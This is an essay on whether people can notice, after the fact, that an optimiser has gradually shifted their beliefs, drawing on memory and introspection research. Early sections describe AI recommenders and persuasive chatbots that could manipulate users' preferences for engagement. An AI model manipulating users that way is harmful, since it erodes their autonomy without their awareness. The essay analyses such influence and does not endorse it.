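# Can people notice when they have been moved by an optimiser? Detecting gradual influence after the fact

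## What it would take to notice that one has been moved

People's beliefs, values and choices change throughout life, and others cause some of those changes on purpose. Advertisers compare versions of a message and keep the one that sells best. Recommender systems, the software that picks which posts or videos a user sees next, rank new material by how users responded to earlier material. Chatbots can argue for a position and adjust the argument to the replies they get. Whether people can tell afterwards that any of this has changed them depends on what they are supposed to notice and what counts as noticing it correctly.

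### Optimisers, and what it is to be moved by one

An optimiser is a person, organisation or system that selects its actions by how well they bring about a target outcome, which here is a change in someone's attitudes or choices. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test that fits this definition well. Roughly, something counts as an agent if it would act differently were its actions to have different effects. An advertiser passes because it will drop frightening messages once it learns that they no longer sell. A wet summer may turn voters against a government, but it fails the test because the rain would fall just the same if it cheered them up.

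A thermostat fails the test on its own, because it does not adapt when someone rewires the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat together with the process that created it as the agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward, because these systems adapt only during training. By the same reasoning, a chatbot with fixed parameters might fail the test on its own, while the company that trained it and kept the most convincing version would pass. The optimisation that moved someone may therefore have ended months before the conversation.

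An optimiser can also change people's attitudes without targeting them directly. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes recommender systems that are rewarded for engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, and could earn more reward by making users more predictable. The paper adds that a system may never learn to do this because it lacks the data or training, so an incentive to influence people is not in itself evidence that anyone has been influenced.

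An optimiser has moved a person when the person's attitude, value or choice differs from what it would have been without the optimiser's influence. In consumer law, the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) uses much the same comparison, defining distortion partly by whether the consumer makes a decision "that he would not have taken otherwise".

Whether someone has been moved depends on how they would have been without the influence, not on how they were before it. A person's baseline is the attitude, value or pattern of choices they had before the influence began, and any departure from it is a change, whatever the cause. Someone who drives more cautiously at thirty than at eighteen has changed, perhaps without anyone influencing them. A smoker who would have quit in January if not for a tobacco company's campaign smokes as he did in December,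 but the company has still moved him.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, quantified both comparisons in a simulation. They modelled users whose tastes shift as they use a recommender, and trained one recommender by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. The items users chose scored 7.49 when judged by their tastes at the time of each choice, but −0.08 when judged by the tastes they started with. The same items scored −1.09 when judged by the tastes the users would have developed with a recommender that served content at random, which the researchers used as a stand-in for having no recommender. The simulated users' tastes would have moved away from where the trained recommender took them, so comparing only with their starting tastes would have understated its influence.

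The users were invented and the setting was built to reward shifting their tastes, so the numbers don't measure how much real recommenders move people. The random recommender is also a rough substitute. The researchers would have preferred to know how tastes develop in someone with access to all content and full control over their own development, but nobody can collect data on such a person.

### Why noticing a change is not yet noticing a wrong

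Ordinary learning and growing up also change people, often for the better. For this reason, Carroll, Chan and their co-authors object to measuring harm against a person's initial state. A news recommender that keeps its readers well informed, for example, changes their beliefs every day. Noticing that one's views have changed over ten years does not by itself show that anything is wrong.

An optimiser can move someone without wronging them. A health service that tests several reminder letters and sends the one that brings most patients to their appointments is an optimiser, and few patients would complain. Under the 2005 directive, the trader must therefore have appreciably impaired the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, as well as changed the decision. For AI systems, the European Commission's *Recital 29*, an explanatory note to the EU's AI Act, ties the prohibition on manipulation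 to likely significant harm and excludes common, lawful advertising from it.

Many philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, but *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points to guilt trips, which are manipulative even when the target can see what is going on. Someone who has all the facts about their own change, including whether the influence was hidden, still has to judge whether it wronged them, based on how it worked and what harm it did.

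### Four things a person might notice

The question "did you notice?" can mean any of four things. Source detection is noticing that something is trying to steer you. Change detection is noticing that your attitude, value or choice pattern has changed. Attribution is correctly identifying what caused the change, and dating is correctly saying when it happened.

Discussions of manipulation mostly concern source detection. Carroll, Chan and their co-authors define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences, so covert influence defeats source detection. Noticing an attempt does not always protect a person from it. The European Commission's note covers people who are aware of a technique but cannot resist it, as well as people who never perceive it.

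A few invented cases show how far the four can come apart.

A shopper notices that a supermarket's app keeps promoting the shop's own coffee. She finds the promotion clumsy and believes she still buys the same coffee as before. Her receipts show the shop's coffee in three baskets out of four, up from one in four a year earlier. Because she noticed the promotion but not the change in her buying, she can't say what caused the change or when it happened.

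A man finds a letter he once wrote to the local paper opposing a bypass that he now supports. He can see that he has changed his mind, but he is wrong about when it happened, what caused it and who was behind it. He attributes the change to his daughter's move last spring to a village with heavy traffic. In fact, he was persuaded the previous autumn by a developer's leaflets, which he had taken for council notices.

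People can correctly identify what changed their view and still be wrong about the nature of the source, the date and the size of the change. Suppose a podcast listener says, correctly, that the programme persuaded her to support stricter immigration rules. She thinks the host is speaking his mind, but his producers choose each week's message by its effect on listeners' survey answers. She also thinks she changed her mind this year, when it happened two years ago, and she remembers starting out undecided, although her first survey answer was firm opposition.

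Someone can also date a change correctly but be wrong about its cause and about their views before and after it. A student recalls going off a political party in March, and her survey answers show a change that month. She believes she went from keen to lukewarm, but her answers went from lukewarm to hostile. She attributes the change to a speech, but a rival party's paid posts, which she read as news, caused it.

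This independence is limited. Someone who denies having changed could name the cause or date of the change only by luck, so attribution and dating require at least a rough awareness of change. Source detection doesn't require that awareness, because people regularly notice attempts to steer them that have no effect.

### Noticing at the time and noticing afterwards

A person can notice an influence while it is happening or work it out later, using different evidence in each case. At the time, the person has the message itself, any label that marks it as paid for, and any feeling of being pushed. Afterwards, the person has memory, whatever records exist, and sometimes new information, such as a journalist's account of how a campaign chose its targets. A voter may recognise a slanted advertisement on the day she sees it and have forgotten it by the election. Another may notice nothing for a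 year and then learn from a leaked document who was paying for the posts she read.

Someone who hears a good argument and thinks "I was wrong about that" can notice the change, its apparent cause and its date all at once. Gradual influence offers no such moment, because each message shifts the person slightly if at all. They could detect the source at any stage, but they can detect a large change only afterwards, by comparing their views at times that are far apart.

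Carroll, Chan and their co-authors point out that merely asking people afterwards whether a system changed them may incline them to say yes, because people tend to agree with what a question suggests. A "yes" is therefore weak evidence that someone noticed a change until it is checked against an external source.

### What would show that the person is right

Source detection requires knowing what the optimiser selected for, what it tested, and whether it would have acted differently if people had responded differently. Outsiders seldom have this information. Studying a recommender in use generally requires permission from the company that runs it, and as Carroll, Chan and their co-authors observe, companies rarely allow research that might embarrass them.

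People's reports of whether their beliefs have changed can be checked against a record of what they believed earlier. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, explain that asking people whether they have changed is not enough, because they can answer accurately only if they remember correctly where they started. They had 128 undergraduates rate, on a nine-point scale, how far they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Seven to eleven weeks later, the students read a one-sided text on the subject, rated their belief again, and tried to reproduce their original answer. On a scale recoded so that low numbers mean strong support for a student's original view, students whose text contradicted that view moved from 2.23 to 4.02 on average, but recalled having started at 3.58. This error could be detected only because the first questionnaire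 had recorded their original answers.

Attributing a change of opinion to a suspected cause requires a comparison group of similar people whom the cause did not reach. Wolfe and Williams assigned the texts at random, and students whose text agreed with them also moved towards the middle of the scale, from 2.06 to 2.48. The text is unlikely to have caused this shift, since it supported their view. Part of the reason is probably that the researchers had admitted only students with strong opinions, and people selected for extreme answers tend to give milder ones next time, whatever they read. This presumably also explains some of the larger shift among students who read the opposing text. The effect of the opposing text relative to the supporting one is the difference between the two shifts, about 1.4 points.

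That figure is an average, so it supports the claim that the contrary text moved the group but doesn't show which students it moved, since no student read both texts for the first time. Someone who wants to know what caused their own change can't observe what they would have believed otherwise, and has to reason from what happened to similar people.

Dating a change in someone's views takes repeated measurements. Two measurements several weeks apart can show that a change happened between them, but not when. In the spanking study, the experimenters knew when the students read the text and could reasonably date the shift to then. Someone with only the two questionnaires could not have told whether the students were persuaded in an afternoon or drifted over two months.

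### A sixty-week example

The following invented case combines these points, and later calculations use its numbers. Each week a woman rates her support for a policy from 0 (complete opposition) to 100 (complete support), starting at 35. She reads a news feed whose operator selects stories by how much they increase readers' support for the policy. The feed raises her rating by half a point a week for sixty weeks, from 35 to 65. Without the feed, it would have stayed at 35. Her baseline therefore matches what she would otherwise have thought, which is rarely so in real cases, and the feed caused all of the change.

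Her individual answers vary around this rising trend because her mood, the day's headlines and slight differences in how she reads the scale push each one up or down. Their standard deviation around the trend, a measure of how widely they scatter, is 10 points. If the scatter follows the usual bell shape, about two in three answers fall within 10 points of the trend.

A crossing point is the time at which a person crosses a stated line. If 50 divides opposing the policy from supporting it, her crossing point is when she goes from opponent to supporter. Somebody has to state the line, because a line at 40 would give an earlier crossing point and a line at 60 a later one.

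She could tell that she has changed by looking back at her first few ratings. To find out whether the feed was responsible, she would need the ratings of similar readers whose stories arrived in order of publication, and to find out when she changed, she would need all her weekly ratings. Most people who read a news feed for sixty weeks have none of these records, only their present opinion and their memory of the earlier one.

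## The view that people rebuild their past attitudes from their present ones

Someone with no records can detect a change in their attitudes only by comparing what they think now with what they remember thinking before. Many psychologists believe that people usually reconstruct their past attitudes from their present ones and their assumptions about themselves, rather than retrieving a stored memory. If so, an influence that changes someone's present attitude also tends to change their memory of the old one, and the comparison may not reveal the change.

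### Ross's theory

The psychologist Michael Ross set out the best-known version of this view in 1989. As Wolfe and Williams describe it, people recalling a past attitude start from their present attitude to the topic. They then infer the past attitude by applying an implicit theory, a usually unspoken assumption about whether an attitude of that kind is likely to have stayed the same or changed.

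If people recalled their attitudes purely in this way, the attitude they recalled would equal their present attitude minus the change they assumed. They would miss the difference between the real change and the assumed one. The woman whose news feed raised her support for a policy from 35 to 65 would recall starting at 65 if she assumed that her views were stable, and so would miss all 30 points. If she assumed that she had warmed to the policy by 10 points, she would recall 55 and miss 20.

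Her neighbour's support for the policy has always been at 65, but he assumes it has risen by 15 points, as it has for most people he knows. He therefore recalls starting at 50 and imagines a change that never happened. Someone else might assume the right amount of change by chance, and would then describe their past attitude correctly without remembering it.

The theory therefore predicts that people will miss real changes when they expect stability and report changes that never happened when they expect change. Research on attitude polarisation offers a likely example of the second error. People who read arguments on both sides of a controversial issue often report that their views have become more extreme, but Wolfe and Williams point out that ratings taken before and after the reading tend not to show this. The readers may have reported a change because they assumed that thinking hard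 about an issue strengthens one's opinion of it.

People also expect to improve over time. In *The Totalitarian Ego*, a review of how people revise their own histories, Greenwald (1980) argued that people often see progress where there has been none when they compare their past and present selves. He admitted that few researchers had yet studied this directly. His evidence was mostly indirect, such as findings that people expect to do better at each new attempt at a task they care about.

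It is usually sensible for people to assume that their political and social attitudes have stayed much the same. *Measuring change and stability in personal culture using panel data* examined 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, which interviewed the same people repeatedly between 2006 and 2014. Most of the change in their answers looked like short-lived fluctuation or measurement error, though lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on high-profile issues. Because the assumption of stability is usually about right, people rarely discover that they are making it. The assumption is wrong when something has caused a lasting change in their views, as a successful optimiser does.

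### Students who forgot which side they had been on

George Goethals and Richard Reckman published a striking demonstration in 1973, which Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described in detail in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. Goethals and Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing (transporting children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to achieve racial integration). One to two weeks later, they invited the students to discuss busing in groups. Each group had three students who shared a view on busing, either for or against, and a fourth who was secretly working for the researchers. The fourth student came prepared with persuasive arguments and argued against the others' view throughout.

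After the discussions, students who had opposed busing were much less hostile to it, and most of those who had supported it were now against it. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original opinion as accurately as they could, and reminded them that their answers would be checked against the original questionnaire. Control students recalled their opinions very accurately, but among students who had been through the discussions, the original opponents remembered being much more favourable than they had been, and the original supporters remembered having, on average, opposed busing.

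The former supporters even recalled having been more hostile to busing than the former opponents recalled having been. Ordinary forgetting does not easily explain this. If the students had forgotten their answers and guessed, the two groups' averages should have been about the same. If they had half remembered, the former supporters should still have recalled being more favourable than the former opponents did. Something moved their recollections in the same direction as the discussion had moved their opinions. The reversal alone would be weak evidence, because two group averages can change places by chance, but it fits the rest of the result.

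A wish to look consistent is a weaker explanation here than usual, because the students knew that the researchers could catch them out. They also seem not to have noticed their views changing. Some nodded along as the planted student spoke. Afterwards, most said that the discussion had broadened their awareness of the issues or supported what they already thought, and none said that it had changed their position. These statements are weaker evidence than the recall scores, since a teenager may not want to admit to being persuaded by another.

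Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had found much the same in 1970 without a persuasive opponent. They recorded the opinions of university students who favoured student control over the curriculum. A week later, the students agreed to write an essay against it, under conditions that made them feel they had chosen to. Writing such an essay reliably shifts people towards the position they argue for, and Greenwald puts the shift here at about 10 points on a 60-point scale. The researchers asked some of the students to recall their opinion from the week before, and their answers were also wrong by about 10 points, so in effect they reported their new opinion as their old one. Control participants recalled their earlier opinion without difficulty, and Greenwald notes that a later experiment by Wixon and Laird confirmed the result.

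The accurate control groups show that a week or two was not enough, on its own, to produce errors this large. They don't show that the control students retrieved a memory, because a student whose opinion has not moved will also give the right answer by assuming that it has not moved. Reconstruction and retrieval therefore both predict accurate recall in the control group.

### Outside the laboratory

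The experiments cover a week or two, but an optimiser may influence someone for years. According to Wolfe and Williams, Gregory Markus found the same kind of error in 1986 when he compared people's recorded political attitudes with their recollections of them, which leaned towards their current views. McFarland and Ross found it in 1987 in people's memories of how satisfied they had been with the person they were dating.

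Voters make similar mistakes about how they voted. Schoen (2011) reports that studies that interviewed the same people more than once, in several democracies, found that a considerable number misreported their vote in an earlier election. Many named the party they now preferred. Researchers who rely on such answers therefore overestimate voters' loyalty. These errors are harder to attribute to a vague question, because a vote is a definite act, while an attitude may be vague from the start. Some respondents, however, may remember how they voted and prefer not to say.

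People also misjudge what they used to know. In experiments by Baruch Fischhoff that Greenwald describes, participants judged how likely given answers to general knowledge questions were to be correct. The experimenters told some of them the correct answers first and asked what they would have said without being told. These participants credited themselves with substantially more knowledge than uninformed people had. By the same process, someone who learns a fact from a campaign may come to feel that they knew it all along.

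### The spanking experiments

Wolfe and Williams report the fullest numbers, from two experiments on views about spanking. They chose the topic because undergraduates hold varied views on it, know little of the research and mostly have no children, so a text had a fair chance of changing their minds.

The 128 students in the first experiment came from a pool of 548 who had answered between 1 and 3 or between 7 and 9 on the nine-point scale. Both texts were about 1,900 words long. One argued that spanking makes children more compliant and that the studies finding harm were flawed. The other set out evidence of long-term harm. After a break and some memory tests on the text, the students rated their belief again on an otherwise blank sheet. The experimenter took that sheet away before handing them another, on which they had to circle the number they had circled at the start of the semester.

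The second experiment repeated the procedure with 117 students and a gap of six to ten weeks. These students read the text on paper as they would for an exam, and could underline and take notes, whereas those in the first experiment had read on a screen that showed one sentence at a time. The table gives the averages for both experiments, with low numbers again meaning strong support for a student's original view. Real movement is the rating after reading minus the first answer, and recalled movement is the same rating minus the first answer as the student remembered it.

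| Experiment and text | First answer | After reading | Recalled first answer | Real movement | Recalled movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 | 1.79 | 0.44 |
| First, agreeing text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Second, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 | 1.74 | 0.44 |
| Second, agreeing text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 | 0.32 | −0.10 |

In the first experiment, students who read the opposing text moved 1.79 points but remembered moving 0.44. In the second, they moved 1.74 points and again remembered 0.44. Both groups remembered about a quarter of the change, placing their old belief much closer to their new one than to the answer they had actually given.

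Wolfe and Williams tested how well students had read the text by asking them to recognise sentences from it, answer questions about it and list its evidence. None of these scores predicted how accurately a student recalled their original belief. This lack of correlation is weak evidence, particularly as the students did poorly on the questions in the first experiment, but it gives no support to the idea that only inattentive readers misremember their earlier beliefs.

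The remembered quarter has two possible explanations, and averages cannot distinguish between them. The students may have faintly remembered their first answer and moved their estimate part of the way back towards it. Or they may have remembered nothing and assumed that the long argument they had just read against their view had probably shifted them a little.

### How much of the error is reconstruction?

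In both experiments, students who read the agreeing text also misremembered their first answers, recalling them as 0.42 points milder than they were, though nobody had argued against them. Several ordinary causes would produce this error. Some of the students selected for their strong first answers usually held milder views, and they would err towards the middle if they recalled their usual view instead of the number they had circled that day. Students who had answered 1, at the end of the scale, could misremember only in the milder direction. Forgetting would also produce the error if people who had no idea what they had said chose a moderate answer.

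These causes should have affected both randomly assigned groups about equally, so subtracting one group's error from the other's removes their effect. Readers of the opposing text were wrong by 1.35 points in the first experiment and 1.30 in the second. Subtracting 0.42, the error among readers of the agreeing text, leaves 0.93 and 0.88. So roughly a third of the error among readers of the opposing text would probably have occurred whichever text they had read, and the rest came from reading the opposing one.

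By the same subtraction, the opposing text shifted the students' beliefs by 1.37 points in the first experiment and 1.42 in the second, and shifted their recollections of their starting point by 0.93 and 0.88. The students therefore noticed 0.44 of the 1.37 points (32%) and 0.54 of the 1.42 (38%), so a third is a fairer estimate than a quarter of how much of the text's effect they noticed.

The comparison is limited because it had no group that read nothing. The agreeing text may have helped its readers remember their September view by reminding them of their reasons for it. If so, that help explains some of the gap between the groups, and the damage to the other group's memory is smaller than the gap.

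Wolfe and Williams also ran a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that does not. They used it to test whether the opposing text distorted recall by changing students' beliefs or in some other way, such as by confusing them. The part that passed through belief change was 0.94 points in the first experiment (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.43) and 0.87 points in the second (0.48 to 1.42). Neither experiment showed a detectable effect beyond that. This counts against the idea that reading a contrary text muddles people's memories even if it leaves their beliefs alone.

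The study doesn't establish that the new belief caused the false memory. The researchers assigned the texts at random, but they could not assign who changed their beliefs, so the false memory might partly have caused the change in belief. A student who has forgotten how firmly she once answered has less to defend, and a good argument may persuade her more easily.

The scoring adds a further difficulty, because Wolfe and Williams measured both belief change and recall error from the same first answer, so any accident in that answer affects both. Suppose a student's usual view is a 3, but in September she circles 1 because of something she saw that morning. In November she circles 3 and recalls that she circled 3 before. She counts as having changed by two points and misremembered by two points, though her usual view never changed and she recalled it correctly. Students like her make belief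 change and recall error correlate even if nobody is rebuilding past beliefs from present ones. They should be equally common in both groups, so the difference between the groups still stands, but belief change could appear to explain more of that difference than it does.

People's survey answers often vary at random. According to Zaller and Feldman (1992), researchers cannot distinguish a real shift from random fluctuation with only two interviews, and studies with three and five interviews suggest that almost all the instability in people's answers is random. When a person's memory of a past attitude doesn't match their old questionnaire, the mismatch is therefore sometimes due to random error in the original answer.

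The order of the questions does not seem to have affected the results. The students had stated their present belief moments before recalling the old one, so they might have repeated a number that was fresh in their minds. But when Wolfe, Williams and other colleagues varied the order in later research, it made no difference to either answer.

### Was there anything to overwrite?

This evidence supports the claim that people's present attitudes bias their memory of past ones. The stronger claim that persuasion overwrites a stored record is harder to defend, because there may have been no record. Wolfe and Williams suggest that some students had no settled belief about spanking before the questionnaire and made up an answer on the spot. Two months later, those students would have had little to retrieve. Political scientists have long suspected that some survey answers are made up in a similar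 way. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) recall that in 1964 Philip Converse found that people's responses to some questions varied almost at random over time, a pattern he called "non-attitudes", though he found attitudes to symbolic issues much more stable.

If so, the results might not extend to convictions that people have held for years and defended in arguments. Jarrett (2017), in *We're surprisingly unaware of when our own beliefs change*, makes this objection to the spanking study. The students' answers were near the ends of the scale, but a person can circle an extreme number without caring much about the issue. The busing study is better evidence on this point, since Greenwald counts busing as an important issue. But he also notes that Goethals and Reckman did not compare it with a less important one, so they could not show whether importance protects memory. None of these experiments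 changed a deep conviction, and an experiment that did would be hard to arrange.

The mechanism is also unsettled. Wolfe and Williams offer an alternative to Ross's theory, based on how easily things come to mind. After reading the text, a student has the new belief and the reasons for it fresh in mind, and they influence the student's attempt to recall the old one, even if the student doesn't assume that beliefs are stable. Both explanations can be true, and they make the same prediction for people who have changed, but not for people who haven't. A present belief that comes easily to mind would not lead someone to recall a different one, so cases where people remember a change that didn't happen favour Ross's theory.

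Ross's theory is hard to refute unless it specifies in advance who will assume stability and who will assume change. *Implicit Theories and Context in Personal Recollection* (2000), a study of how Romanians remember their political and economic past, points out that Ross accepted that people apply these assumptions only under certain conditions, but did not explore those conditions. Until they are specified, a researcher can wait for the results and then attribute a missed change to an assumption of stability, or an imagined change to an assumption of change. The best test would be to ask people how much they think their views have changed on each of many topics, and see whether their answers predict their errors of recall.

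Someone trying to tell whether they have been moved faces much the same problem whether the old attitude was overwritten, forgotten or never properly stored. The woman with the news feed began as an opponent, well below the dividing line of 50. Nobody knows whether the proportions from a single text hold for sixty weeks of small shifts. If they did, and she remembered a quarter of her 30 points of movement, she would recall starting at 57.5. If she remembered 38%, the higher of the two corrected figures, she would recall starting at about 54. Either way, she would accept that she had become keener on the policy but believe she had supported it from the beginning. She would have to remember more than half of her movement to recall that she was once an opponent.

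## The view that people often know what moved them

People may be poor at remembering their past views and still be good at knowing what drives their choices now. If so, they could accurately state what matters to them today, and a series of such statements over time would record any change. The evidence comes from studies of how well people explain their own choices, most of which respond in some way to a 1977 paper that argued people explain themselves largely by guesswork.

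### Nisbett and Wilson's challenge

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked why they did something, people answer from a general theory about what usually causes such behaviour. Their answer will be correct if the theory happens to fit the case, but a stranger with the same theory could have given the same answer. People should therefore be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

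In their best-known experiment, interviewers posing as consumer researchers in a shop laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone said no.

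In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which hinted at answers to later questions. A student who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, might be more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. The hints raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

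People also reported influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib had no detectable effect on how much the extract moved readers, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. The best support for the theory is that students who had read the shorter version, and so had never experienced the description in context, predicted much the same effect.

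### What the stocking shoppers got wrong

Nisbett and Wilson admitted they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also accepted that another cause may often have mattered more than the one they were studying. In the detergent study, if 10% of students would have given the expected answer without a hint, then about half of the 20% who gave it after a hint would have done so anyway. So a student who said she thought of Tide because her mother used it may have been right.

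In a 1978 reply, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller raised two broader objections. They argued that Nisbett and Wilson's theory was hard to refute, because it treated wrong explanations as evidence against introspection and correct ones as lucky guesses. They also objected to the standard of accuracy, because experimenters discover an influence by comparing groups in different conditions, while each participant experiences only one. A shopper could confirm that position had affected her only if she knew what she would have chosen had the stockings been in a different order. Smith and Miller thought researchers should ask when, rather than whether, people have access to their mental processes.

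The objection about comparison excuses the shopper, but anyone who wants to know whether they have been moved still needs the comparison she lacked.

Other critics doubt that the shoppers were wrong. In a 2014 review of claims about unconscious influence on decisions, Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested that position may have affected the choice only indirectly. Shoppers may inspect the goods from left to right and, finding no difference, favour the last pair they see. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that shoppers hold off choosing until they have seen more of the goods. If so, a shopper who said the last pair seemed best may have described her decision correctly, even though the order in which she saw the stockings helped produce it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper on the experiment, similarly argues that critics of introspection confuse a mental process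 with its causes, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection.

Even if this defence succeeds, it doesn't show that a shopper can tell when she has been moved. Suppose a shopkeeper tries different arrangements and finds that the expensive pair sells best on the right. A customer who buys it may describe her reasoning accurately without knowing that the arrangement moved her.

### Shaping speech with a murmur

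Psychologists had already argued for years about whether people notice when someone is gradually changing their behaviour. In 1955 Joel Greenspoon reported an experiment in which students said whatever single words came to mind. Greenspoon murmured "mmm-hmm" whenever a student said a plural noun, and plural nouns became more common. He excluded the few students who could state the connection and found the effect among the rest. It looked as though one person could gradually shape another's speech without the other noticing. Psychologists called this verbal conditioning.

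Greenspoon asked only a few short questions about what the students noticed, and Don Dulany showed in 1961 why this might not be enough. A student who says "diamonds" and hears a murmur may think she should stay on the subject, so she says "rubies" and "pearls". These are plurals too, so she hears more murmurs even though her theory is wrong. When the experimenter later asks what the murmur meant, she says nothing about plurals, and he records her as unaware. Dulany found that students who held this sort of theory produced more plurals, while those who didn't showed little sign of learning.

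Charles Spielberger and his colleagues ran related experiments in which the experimenter said "good" when participants began a sentence with "I" or "we". They interviewed participants at length, moving from open questions to more specific ones. Some participants who would have seemed unaware in a short interview could explain in a longer one that the praise followed those pronouns. Learning occurred mostly among people who had noticed this.

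This doesn't prove that noticing came first. A student might drift towards plurals, hear herself doing it and only then work out why. A detailed interview might also suggest the answer to her. Douglas DeNike dealt with both problems in 1964 by having students write down their thoughts about the experiment at intervals as it went on. Their behaviour changed around the time they first wrote down the correct connection, which suggests that few of them had drifted far without noticing.

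Careful interviews do not always uncover awareness, however. Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave participants a dummy pill before a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. They told some of them that the pill would cause palpitations, trembling and other symptoms that shocks produce. These participants tolerated four times as much current as people who had no pill to blame for their symptoms. In an interview modelled on Spielberger's, only 3 of 12 said that they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. The researchers' account of the mechanism could be wrong, so the other nine may have been right that they never reasoned this way. But as Nisbett and Wilson point out, something about the instructions made the difference, and these participants didn't mention it.

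Researchers who ask short, vague questions may miss people who noticed an influence, but if the questions are too pointed, people who noticed nothing may report one. When Nisbett and Wilson asked students directly about word pairs they had memorised, about a third said the pairs had probably affected their answers. For one of these hints, nobody reported an effect. For another, 2.44 times as many students reported an effect as it was estimated to have influenced.

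### What a fair test of awareness requires

Newell and Shanks proposed four criteria for judging whether an experiment has measured awareness properly:

- **Reliability:** factors that do not affect the behaviour, such as fear of looking foolish, should not affect the measure of awareness either.
- **Relevance:** the questions should concern the information that actually guided the behaviour, which may differ from what the experimenter had in mind.
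- **Immediacy:** the experimenter should ask during the behaviour or as soon as possible afterwards, before people forget.
- **Sensitivity:** people should have the same cues when answering as they had when acting, so that they have a good chance of retrieving what they knew.

Greenspoon's questions were not very sensitive, and they did badly on relevance because a student could be guided by a theory about jewels and still count as unaware for not mentioning plurals. Researchers in the stocking experiment questioned shoppers immediately, but their questions may have failed on relevance if shoppers compared the pairs one after another and position determined only the order of comparison.

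When influence is gradual, it is hard to question people soon after it happens. If a researcher waited until the end of the sixty weeks to ask the woman with the news feed whether she had noticed a slant, she might say no because she never noticed one or because she had forgotten noticing it.

### A hundred choices between homes or films

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran a test that meets most of these criteria. Across five studies, they examined how accurately people can say what mattered to them in a series of choices. Of the 1,144 participants, 723 made the choices and 421 watched someone else choose.

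Each person who made choices faced 100 pairs of options described by nine attributes. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third they were real films, and participants later had to watch the trailer for one they had chosen. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not say they would have to describe it afterwards. Participants then rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said whether they had used certain shortcuts.

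The researchers inferred what had actually mattered from the choices. In the standard model, each attribute has a weight, and the value of an option is

*value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉*

where *x* is how the option scores on an attribute and *w* is the weight that the person gives it. The model treats people as more likely to choose the option with the higher value. If someone keeps picking the larger home even when its kitchen is worse, the model gives size a high weight and the kitchen a low one.

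Many people simplify this calculation. They may base the choice on one attribute, weight several equally, or consider only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Morris and colleagues fitted six models covering the possible combinations of these shortcuts, and the model with no shortcuts best described only 40% of participants. Earlier studies had assumed everyone weighed everything, which probably made people look less self-aware than they were.

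The main measure of accuracy was the correlation between each person's nine reported weights and the nine inferred from their choices. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who made choices | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
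| Average without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Correctly reported all the shortcuts they did or didn't use | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the participants in the home studies based their choices on a single attribute, so they could score close to 1 by naming it. Excluding them lowers the averages only slightly. People's high scores also didn't come only from knowing which attributes they had ignored. When the researchers looked only at each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, the averages were 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42. People were less accurate about their shortcuts, but they still did two to three times better than the one in six expected from guessing.

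These results surprised specialists. The researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. The mean prediction was 0.44, and only three people predicted 0.80. Senior faculty were furthest off, with a mean of 0.32.

### Why the observers matter

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right about causes that are noticeable and plausible, such as the size of a home printed in a table, so accurate reports do not by themselves refute their view. Participants might also have worked out their preferences by looking back over their own choices, as an outsider would.

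Morris and colleagues therefore paired each of the 421 observers with someone who had already made the choices. Each observer saw the same 100 pairs and the option that person had picked from each, then answered the same questions about how the person had chosen. If people know their own weights only from general theories or from watching their own behaviour, an attentive observer should know those weights equally well.

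Observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices, with an average correlation of about 0.63 compared with 0.80 for homes, and about 0.32 compared with 0.57 for films. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the gap, because the observers earned a bonus for accuracy and the choosers didn't. The choosers evidently had information that the observers lacked, which may have been direct awareness of their own thinking. Even so, the observers' 0.63 shows that people could achieve much of the accuracy about homes without introspection.

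The choosers might instead have relied on private knowledge they already had about themselves. Someone who has long known that she hates small homes can report giving size a high weight without having observed herself deciding. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers were no better at judging people of similar demographic background. These checks are fairly weak, because people of the same age, race and gender can have quite different ideas about themselves.

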